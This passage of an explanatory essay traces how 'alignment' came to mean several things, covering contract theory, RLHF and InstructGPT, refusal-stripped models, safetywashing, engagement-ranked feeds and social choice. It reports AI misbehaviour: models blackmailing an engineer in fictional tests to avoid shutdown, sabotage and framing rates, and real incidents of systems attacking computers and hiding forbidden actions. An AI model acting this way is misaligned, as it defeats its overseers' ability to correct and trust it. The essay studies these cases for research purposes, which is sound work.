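The discussion also showed that the word "contract" was ambiguous. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had objected to Hanson that economists assume somebody can enforce contracts, which might not be true of a very powerful AI. Another reader answered that people will delegate to AI by shaping what it wants, as they do now by writing software, so there will be no legal contract to enforce. Armstrong was discussing agreements that someone has to enforce from outside, as a court does with a legal contract, while the other reader was discussing the AI's own goals, which need no enforcement if training gets them right.

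### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison works well for hidden information. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) uses it to organise the problems of companies that adopt language models. Before choosing a model, a company cannot see its faults, like the buyer of a used car. Economists recommend screening, in which the buyer investigates, and signalling, in which the seller volunteers information. A company could screen a language model by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the signal could be the "model card", a description that the developer publishes. Once the model is in use, the company cannot watch everything it does and has to monitor its output.

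The signalling part of the analogy is weaker than it looks. In Michael Spence's classic theory, an employer can infer ability from a degree because less able people find it harder to get one. But a model card is not much harder to write for a bad model than for a good one. It also comes from the developer, so a company that relies on it has to decide whether to trust the developer.

The comparison with contracts also holds for proxies, as the garage and boat race examples show, and for delegation. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) can create other agents to help it. Under a long-standing legal rule, a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal.

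The comparison with contracts fails mainly where economists and lawyers rely on characteristics of human beings. Kolt, along with Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, discusses most of the differences in this table.

| | With a person | With an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pay** | People want money, so a bonus changes what they do | A model need not want money, and teaching it to would create a new conflict of interest |
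| **Sanctions** | People fear fines, prison, dismissal and disgrace | A model need not fear any of them, and a capable one might resist a shutdown |
| **Shared background** | People know what their community will punish, and mostly care | A model may know the norms without giving them enough weight |
| **Fixed preferences** | The principal takes the agent's wants as given and designs the pay around them | Designers shape what the model pursues, but cannot be sure what they have produced |

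The last difference both helps and hinders AI developers. A developer can try to train an AI system to have different goals, whereas an employer cannot retrain a greedy manager to be generous. But an employer can safely assume that the manager wants money, and a developer can make no equally safe assumption about an AI system's goals.

Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. They are meant for agents who could do the job but would rather not, whereas AI agents frequently fail because they can't do it, like a customer-service bot that gives wrong information about an unfamiliar case. Such a bot may be perfectly aligned under Christiano's definition, but Kolt defines the alignment problem as building agents that pursue their goals "reliably and safely", so the mistake counts as an alignment failure.

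### Agency law and contracts for AI agents

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as brokers and company directors. It is doubtful that this law applies directly to software, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary published in 2006, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. Kolt therefore uses the law to identify problems, and does not expect lawsuits against the software. He recommends making AI agents' activities more visible, dividing liability among the people who build and use them, and designing agents to respect the interests of society as well as those of their users. Liability partly makes up for the lack of sanctions against models, because companies fear lawsuits.

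Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, treat agency law as a specification of what software should do. Suppose you tell an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then pick up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The legal question is whether the assistant could reasonably believe that you would have agreed. The answer is probably yes, since the document was urgent and you gave no other directions. The robot with the boxes lacked this kind of gap-filling, much of which lawyers have already written down.

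They also want developers to train models to be loyal to the user. In their example, a user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300. The more expensive shop may campaign against animal cruelty, a cause the agent learned to favour in training. Or the shop may pay a commission to the company that runs the agent. The user loses $50 in both cases, but the first is a value-specification failure if nobody meant the agent to put animal welfare above the user's instructions. The second is a conflict of interest, because the agent is doing what the company wants.

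Training for loyalty could help with the first case. In the second, the company that would have to do the training also collects the commission, so it needs a reason to give that up. Desai and Riedl expect lawsuits and public scrutiny to provide one. Even a willing company would have to get the training right. Agency law gives developers a better description of what to aim for, but it doesn't give them a new way to achieve it. Kolt remarks that turning the duty of loyalty into something an AI agent can follow is, at some level, the alignment problem itself.

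*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) separates coordination from cooperation, as Gulati and colleagues do in management. It recommends algorithms for coordination, for example to divide a budget among several AI agents. It recommends contracts that pay by results for cooperation, on the assumption that an AI agent acts as if it wanted to maximise payment minus costs.

In one experiment, a provider can answer a request with any of three models. The user wants the best model but cannot see which one the provider used, and the provider saves money by using a cheaper one. The user can see the answer's length for free, and can pay to have the answer compared with a reference answer from a more expensive model. Under the best contract, the user pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. The user has short answers checked against the reference, and pays $0.47 for those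 that compare well. On average, the user does 14 per cent better than with the best simpler contract, which bases payment only on length.

The contract is calculated from data on the models' answers, so it shows what a profit-maximising provider would do and is not evidence that a model wants to be paid. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen accept that their assumption partly conflates AI agents with the companies that provide them. They also cite a decline in how well Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, handled complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator traced the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read the decline as a sign that AI agents economise like self-interested workers. But Anthropic chose those settings, so the episode is better evidence about providers than about agents.

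Payment by results therefore addresses the first of Bostrom's two problems, the one between people. It can give a provider a reason to use a better model, but the model's goals still depend on its training. The contract also needs a good measure of results, since paying for each closed ticket would bring back policy X.

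## Alignment becomes a property of commercial products, from 2020

When MIRI and Christiano adopted the word "alignment", it mostly concerned machines that nobody had built yet. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate and summarise but often didn't do what its customers asked. OpenAI's researchers called this a lack of alignment and found a way to reduce the problem. Alignment thus became a property that companies could add to their products, and customers could soon complain about it.

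### Why GPT-3 didn't follow instructions

GPT-3 learned from web pages by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model trained this way treats an instruction as the beginning of a text, and the most likely continuation is not always an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, presumably because such assignments often come in lists. Another prompt asked what a list in a piece of code was for. GPT-3 answered about half the time, but in one response it offered four multiple-choice answers without picking one.

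GPT-3 did better when users put a few worked examples in the prompt, so lack of ability was only part of the problem. Ouyang and colleagues called the training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In the terms Hubinger and colleagues had introduced, this is an outer alignment gap, though an unusual one, since nobody had chosen next-word prediction to describe what customers wanted.

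### Preference training, step by step

OpenAI's solution was preference training, which adjusts a language model with human or AI judgments of which answers are better. The form it used, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came from earlier experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano had led some of those experiments, and he was also one of the authors of the 2022 paper. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, whom they called labellers, and proceeded as follows:

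1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs.
3. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeller would prefer.
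4. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to score higher.

The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

The probability is 50 per cent if the two rewards are equal, about 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. Training raises the probability of the choices that labellers made.

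In the last step, the model does not simply maximise *r*. For each answer it maximises

*r* − β log(*p*(new) / *p*(old)),

where *p*(new) is the probability that the model now gives this answer, *p*(old) is the probability after step 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely costs the model about 2.3β. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for the labellers. Without it, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate, much as the support bot drifted towards closing tickets.

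The penalty doesn't help if the labellers' own judgments are poor. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the trained model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected they had caused such answers by telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

### InstructGPT and what it was aligned with

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for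 GPT-3.

These figures measure which answers labellers preferred, and labellers can prefer a false answer. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. But both groups were hired through the same two firms, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

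The researchers wanted models to "act in accordance with the user's intention". In practice, they counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, criteria they took from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. A helpful model helps the user with their task. An honest one doesn't invent information or mislead, and a harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment.

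Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness were all hard to measure. Labellers judged helpfulness, but they hadn't written most of the prompts and had to guess what the user meant. Honesty depends on what a model believes, which the researchers couldn't observe, so they tested whether its statements were true. To measure harmlessness, they first asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the answer. They asked other questions instead, including whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, which is a standard for a product.

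The three criteria, helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, can conflict, for example when a user asks for something dangerous. During training, OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness first, and the models were rewarded accordingly. In the final evaluation, the labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers "really care about".

This sense of "aligned" is broader than Christiano's, because competence became part of alignment once researchers measured it by the quality of answers. The assistant who bought apples instead of oranges is aligned by his definition, but a labeller who saw only the apples would have marked the assistant down.

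Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", not to human values in general. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers influenced the labellers' choices by writing their instructions, and OpenAI's customers influenced the training by supplying most of the prompts. Those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. The researchers also noted that a customer might want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which could conflict with those people's interests.

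### The alignment tax

Preference training made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning the performance a developer gives up to align a model. They worried that a high tax would encourage people to use capable but unaligned models. Mixing some of the original next-word training into the preference training removed most of the losses, but not all.

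For OpenAI's customers, the benefits of alignment outweighed the alignment tax. The optimisation step for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3, yet it improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger did. The researchers concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training bigger models. Companies therefore had a good commercial reason to do this work even if they cared nothing about the dangers that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described. Ouyang and colleagues noted in a footnote that companies already fine-tuned models on human data all the time. They said those companies wanted models that suited their own businesses, while OpenAI wanted to align general-purpose models.

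### "Aligned" comes to mean "censored"

In most cases, InstructGPT followed instructions even if doing so could cause harm. OpenAI considered this perhaps the model's greatest limitation and planned to train later models to refuse some instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, refused some requests, and many users noticed these refusals more than the training that made it follow instructions.

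Some developers set out to remove refusals from chat models. In *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford explains why he published several models without them. Open models of the time, such as WizardLM, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, so they learned to refuse too. Hartford removed the refusals and the answers he considered biased from the training data, then repeated the training. The page for one of these models, QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, says that responses containing "alignment / moralizing" were removed so that people could add alignment "of any sort" separately.

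Hartford accepted alignment in public chatbots. He thought they should resist explaining how to build bombs, and noted that alignment also protects the company from political, legal and publicity trouble. But he found that ChatGPT's alignment reflected American culture and a progressive bias, and he wanted Republicans, Democrats, Christians and Muslims each to have a model of their own. He argued most bluntly from ownership, writing, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He also pointed out that novelists need villains who do terrible things.

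That sentence is close to Christiano's definition of an aligned AI, with the computer's owner as the operator. Suppose a novelist asks for a murder scene. Hartford would call a model aligned if it refused and unaligned if it wrote the scene. The standard labellers applied when they trained InstructGPT would probably give the opposite result. Under Christiano's definition, the answer depends on whether the operator is the novelist or a company that has forbidden such scenes. Hartford's models also kept most of what preference training had achieved, because ChatGPT's remaining answers still taught them to follow instructions. Somebody still had to decide which answers were biased, and one reader asked whether Hartford was just replacing ChatGPT's bias with his own.

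In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano warned that companies might use alignment techniques to make their systems extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people annoyed by these systems might then turn against alignment research as a whole. He cared about that research mainly because he thought that without it AI was reasonably likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction. He put the total risk at around 10 to 20 per cent.

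Christiano argued that alignment lets developers control how a system behaves, and that which behavior they should choose is a separate question. One company might allow sexual content or political opinions and another might not. Customers could choose between them, and legislators could set limits. Christiano had his own views on such rules but did not think promoting them was his job as an alignment researcher. He counted ChatGPT's invented facts as misalignment because its designers didn't want them, and he thought existing systems were useful for testing alignment techniques.

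One reader doubted that there would be a backlash if customers could find a model to suit them. Christiano compared these customers to people who think most houses are ugly inside. They may find a house they like, but they still have to search for it and spend time in other people's houses. The reader also suggested that a backlash might be reasonable, because if only a few companies can build the best models, a technique that makes AI do what its designers want could give those companies great power over culture. Christiano replied that people with this fear should oppose particular uses of AI, or its development, rather than hope that nobody could control it. Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, accepted the warning about a backlash but disputed that work on existential safety is separate from near-term applications.

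Hartford's post is evidence that the association Christiano feared did form. Hartford doesn't discuss research on catastrophic risk, so the post isn't evidence that the association discredited that research.

### Was it safety work or product development?

Other critics thought the confusion benefited the companies. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Preference training is almost exactly what a company would do to improve a product, and the essay compares it to the focus groups that marketers have long used. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are sensible aims for a chatbot, but it is less clear that they would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded over safety concerns, also featured these aims prominently in marketing its assistant,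 Claude.

The essay adds that the training may change how a model sounds more than what it has learned. Its author asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Neither model used a slur, but both gave a stereotype of a shy, studious and diligent student, whom one called Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen.

The author concedes that most people at OpenAI probably mean what they say and that these methods may help with concrete harms, but remains suspicious of the motives behind the research, finding it "a bit too coincidental" that the main research directions are so good for business. That suspicion can't settle whether the methods make models safer, since a method may both sell a product and make it safer. To settle that, one needs to know whether the measures of safety improve for any reason other than that the models are getting better at everything.

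In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether more capable models also score higher on safety tests. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. The researchers gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on tests of safety. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the two rankings were identical, while a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe.

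| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation, as judged by language models | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer to another model's | 62.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
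| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoids social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

Pairs of general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the study's two measures of alignment with human preferences, correlated with capability about as closely. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined also correlated closely with capability. A company could raise its score on any of these by training a larger model, and present the higher score as progress on safety. Sycophancy, however, got worse as models became more capable, so reducing it needed separate work.

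Given the correlations, a higher alignment score for a new and bigger model is poor evidence that anyone has made it safer. But the correlations don't show that preference training achieves nothing, because they compare different models, not the same model before and after training. With InstructGPT, labellers' ratings rose a long way without any increase in the model's size.

Developers defend this approach by saying that working on products gave them methods they could test. Ouyang and colleagues argued that earlier alignment research had been rather abstract, and that serving real customers showed them what worked. They admitted that their approach does not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems.

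Newer work meets some of Ren and colleagues' demands. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents had to improve safety scores while largely preserving general ability. Their best methods also worked on a test they had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Greater capability does not explain these safety improvements. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that public tests can already measure, and the critics worried mainly about dangers that nobody can yet measure this way.

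### What developers mean by it now

Anthropic uses "alignment" for work on both its product and the dangers of AI. It describes its alignment team as working to understand the risks of AI models and keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless, and also as developing "the ideal persona" for Claude. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, used both senses in one paragraph of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about alignment in the future.

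The two senses have moved closer together as models have begun to act on their own. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now investigates such incidents much as engineers investigate an accident, to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

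Good behaviour in a product is reassuring about the future only if alignment training carries over to new situations. Anthropic learned in 2025 that it may not, when Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the cause was mainly a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude's alignment training had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the tests it acted alone with access to tools. They think the model responded to this unfamiliar setting by falling back on what it had learned from the internet about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction.

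They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
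| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples look least like the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations like the tests, and the resulting model also did best on a broader check of its behaviour. Training on situations like the tests is risky because it can improve the test score without correcting the underlying fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent,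 although none of the stories was about blackmail.

What a model learns from examples also depends on what it has read before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about the principles they were supposed to follow, then gave them alignment training. Two models that read about different principles could come out of identical alignment training with different values. As with the maze in which every door is red, the training examples fit more than one goal, and a developer who checks only similar situations may not find out which goal the model has learned.

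## Debates about whose values an AI should follow

A developer who could give a model exactly the intended goal would still have to decide whose goal to give it. People have debated that decision mostly using the term "alignment", first in relation to social media feeds, then in arguments about what "human values" means, and recently in arguments about whether alignment is an engineering problem at all. The failures they discuss include both mistakes in a system's goal and conflicts between people who want different things.

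### Were social media feeds the first misaligned AI?

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. Social media companies mostly use these systems to rank posts by predicted engagement, such as the chance that the user will click, comment or keep watching. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, calls the resulting feeds "an example of misaligned AI". He argues that they predict people's short-term preferences very well but exploit something in the brain that overrides the long-term ones. The newsletter jasmi.news quotes him calling them "the first at-scale misaligned AIs".

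A good argument for this view is that engagement is a poor measure of what anybody wants. Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, explains in Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a desire for more. If so, a feed has the same flaw as the support bot with the closure reward. But engagement also sells advertising, so the feed may be doing what its owner wants while serving its users poorly.

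Facebook's internal documents contain evidence for both explanations. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family, which he said would improve their well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the points the company used to measure these "meaningful social interactions":

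| Action | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Without these, ten long, angry comments earned a post 300 points, as much as 300 likes. One BuzzFeed list about white people drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. When Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in summer 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that the ranking did not reward meaningful interaction and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. The data scientists took up his complaint.

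The change was a value-specification failure when judged by the aim Zuckerberg announced. But the company also had a less public aim. Comments and reshares had been falling through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The change worked by that standard. People spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

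Later events look more like a conflict of interest. The ranking boosted posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. Early tests suggested that reducing this boost limited the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for posts about health and civic matters. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such fixes, proposed reducing it more widely. Zuckerberg now knew about the harm but kept the interaction score as the goal. By her account, he was open to testing her proposal but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with that score.

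The answers to the two-question test therefore changed while the ranking stayed much the same. In early 2018, agreement and shared knowledge would probably not have prevented the harm, because the company did not foresee it. A system that did what Zuckerberg said he meant would have prevented it. By 2020 the staff had told him what they knew, and the system was serving the engagement goal he had chosen to protect. The documents give only one side of the dispute. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes another statement, which said that engaging with friends and family was better for people than the alternative.

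The ranking also caused what looks like a coordination failure among politicians. A Polish party estimated that the change had raised its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to make harsh attacks, but "you use what works". Many parties worried about the long-term effects on democracy. If they were sincere, they might all have accepted a rule that bound them equally, even though stopping alone would have put any one of them at a disadvantage.

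### What engagement ranking does to a feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary).

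| Rating | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, so the study supports Altman's complaint only for political tweets. Even there, the study measured what people said they wanted in a survey, which may differ from what they would want after years of use. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. Milli and colleagues also mention experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation.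 But Twitter's own tests had shown that engagement ranking kept people on the site longer, so it served the company.

The researchers then re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user wanted to see them. This made the feed less angry and less partisan, mainly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A feed that gave people what they asked for might therefore please them and still be bad for public debate. However, a larger pool of tweets might have included more civil ones from the other side.

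Many critics describe a conflict between companies and the public as misalignment. Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* blames "misaligned recommendation systems" for the problem with social media, but it describes a tension between the companies' public role of informing people and their private role of making money. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 US states, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The states directly accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children, which would be a conflict of interest. The settlement ended the trial before the jury could decide whether the accusation was true. Its terms restrict what Meta may do with its product, for example by requiring daily time limits for children and banning notifications during school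 hours.

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* is more hopeful. It argues that work on today's recommenders would help researchers align more advanced AI, because the two share several technical problems. That is plausible for problems like telling an angry click from a pleased one. But Stepanov's team already had a partial fix in 2020 and needed permission to use it more widely.

### Direct and social alignment

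Altman defines alignment as getting AI systems to act towards "what we collectively really want". Heather Roff questioned this kind of definition in 2017, in the post that introduced "value alignment" to readers of the blog Duck of Minerva. When she asked people in AI whose values they meant, they typically said the user's, although Russell had written about the values of the human race. Roff concluded that by "value" they meant what economists call a preference, which is whatever a particular person wants.

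Roff imagined an app designed to be its user's best friend. If the app decides that the user is stressed and cancels meetings the user needs to attend, that is a value-specification failure. It would be far worse if the user disliked other people and the app learned to serve that preference well. The app would then be doing what its user meant, and the failure would be a conflict of interest between the user and everyone else. She thought that a value-aligned AI would have to know when to refuse, and that choosing whose preferences count is a moral and political decision.

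A reader replied that real people's preferences nearly always include the well-being of others, so an app that modelled its user properly would take other people into account. This deals with many of the worrying cases, but the reader admitted that it doesn't work for extreme narcissists. It also doesn't help when two considerate people want different things.

Gabriel's 2020 paper for DeepMind separated the technical question of how to put values into a machine from the normative question of which values to put in. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, instead divided the subject by whose goals count:

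- **Direct alignment** means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other people.
- **Social alignment** means that it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

Direct and social alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference with two versions of a story in which Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement and it increases political polarisation. In the first, the polarisation dismays Mark, who had given the system too narrow a goal, so it is a failure of direct alignment. In the second, the software is identical, but Mark finds out about the polarisation and carries on, which is a failure of social alignment. Facebook's ranking arguably went from the first kind of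 failure to the second between 2018 and 2020.

A socially aligned system can still harm some people. If a company's better AI takes customers from a rival, the rival loses, but society generally allows competition. Somebody has to decide which losses are acceptable, and Korinek and Balwit expect governments to do much of this with familiar tools, such as bans on the worst uses and taxes on uses that do both good and harm. They also want rules that apply directly to AI systems. Regulators can check one lending algorithm for bias more easily than they can check the separate decisions of many loan officers.

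### Three people and a reward model

Social alignment assumes that society has preferences, but a group can lack consistent preferences even when each of its members has them. Korinek and Balwit trace this observation to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for padding an expenses claim. The chatbot could give its opinion, set out the arguments on both sides, or decline to advise. Three people rank these replies:

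| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Opinion | Arguments | Decline |
| Ben | Arguments | Decline | Opinion |
| Chloe | Decline | Opinion | Arguments |

Each ranking is reasonable. Chloe, for example, thinks a chatbot should stay out of such matters but be frank if it does speak. Yet two of the three people prefer the opinion to the arguments, two prefer the arguments to declining, and two prefer declining to the opinion, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

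A reward model of the kind OpenAI used for InstructGPT gives each reply a single number, *r*. To agree with all three majorities, it would need

*r*(opinion) > *r*(arguments) > *r*(decline) > *r*(opinion),

which is impossible. With OpenAI's formula, the closest fit gives all three replies the same reward. The model then predicts a 50 per cent chance for each side of every comparison, although the actual votes split two to one. Adding a thousand more raters who disagree in the same way would not change this. Since the rewards are equal, only the penalty for departing from the earlier model still matters, so the chatbot goes on answering this question as it did before. None of the three people chose that.

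Even if a better reward model learned each person's ranking separately and predicted every vote correctly, the chatbot would still have to give one reply. Voting in rounds doesn't solve the problem either, because whoever sets the order of the rounds decides the result. If the first vote is between the opinion and the arguments, the opinion wins and then loses to declining. If the first vote is between the arguments and declining, the arguments win and then lose to the opinion.

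Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when people rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking and satisfy a few mild conditions, unless it lets one person dictate the outcome.

The second question of the two-question test has no answer here, because the three goal-setters meant different things. This is closest to a conflict of interest, since only one of them can have their first choice. Ana, Ben and Chloe could understand each other perfectly and still disagree, though more information might change somebody's mind.

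Korinek and Balwit propose aligning AI with the choices on which people do agree. Suppose all three members of the group would reject a reply that helps the user blackmail the colleague. The chatbot can then rule that reply out, even though the group has no ranking of the other three replies. This works best for small groups, because larger ones agree on less. LaCroix is more pessimistic about humanity as a whole, arguing that values everyone shares, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to guide a machine's choices. But "don't help with blackmail" is fairly specific, and most people would presumably accept it.

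### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers in **pluralistic alignment** try to represent conflicting values instead of averaging them. LaCroix describes several methods. In jury learning, a system models several evaluators and keeps their judgments separate, so it could show that Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree, which the reward model's three equal numbers do not show. The "Habermas Machine" approximates a democratic discussion in which people put forward, debate and revise their views. Other researchers try to represent a range of permissible viewpoints, with no single best answer. But someone has to select the jury or decide which viewpoints are permissible. LaCroix also suspects that companies will tend to go back to averaging because they want products that respond consistently.

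Another option is to let each user choose the values. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built controls with which Twitter users could raise or lower 19 values in their feeds, including caring and achievement. A language model identified the values in each post, and the system re-ranked the feed accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the new order had an average correlation of 0.06 with the engagement order, which means the two were almost unrelated. Ranking by engagement therefore did little to promote or suppress the values these users chose. The experiments tested whether people could recognise the feed that matched their values, which became harder when they combined more values. The study did not test whether the new feeds made anyone better off.

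Individual choice works well when it affects only the person choosing. It works less well for political news. Milli and colleagues built a feed from users' own wishes, and it removed many tweets from those users' political opponents. Individual choice cannot work when one decision applies to everyone, such as how an AI system allocates a city's police patrols.

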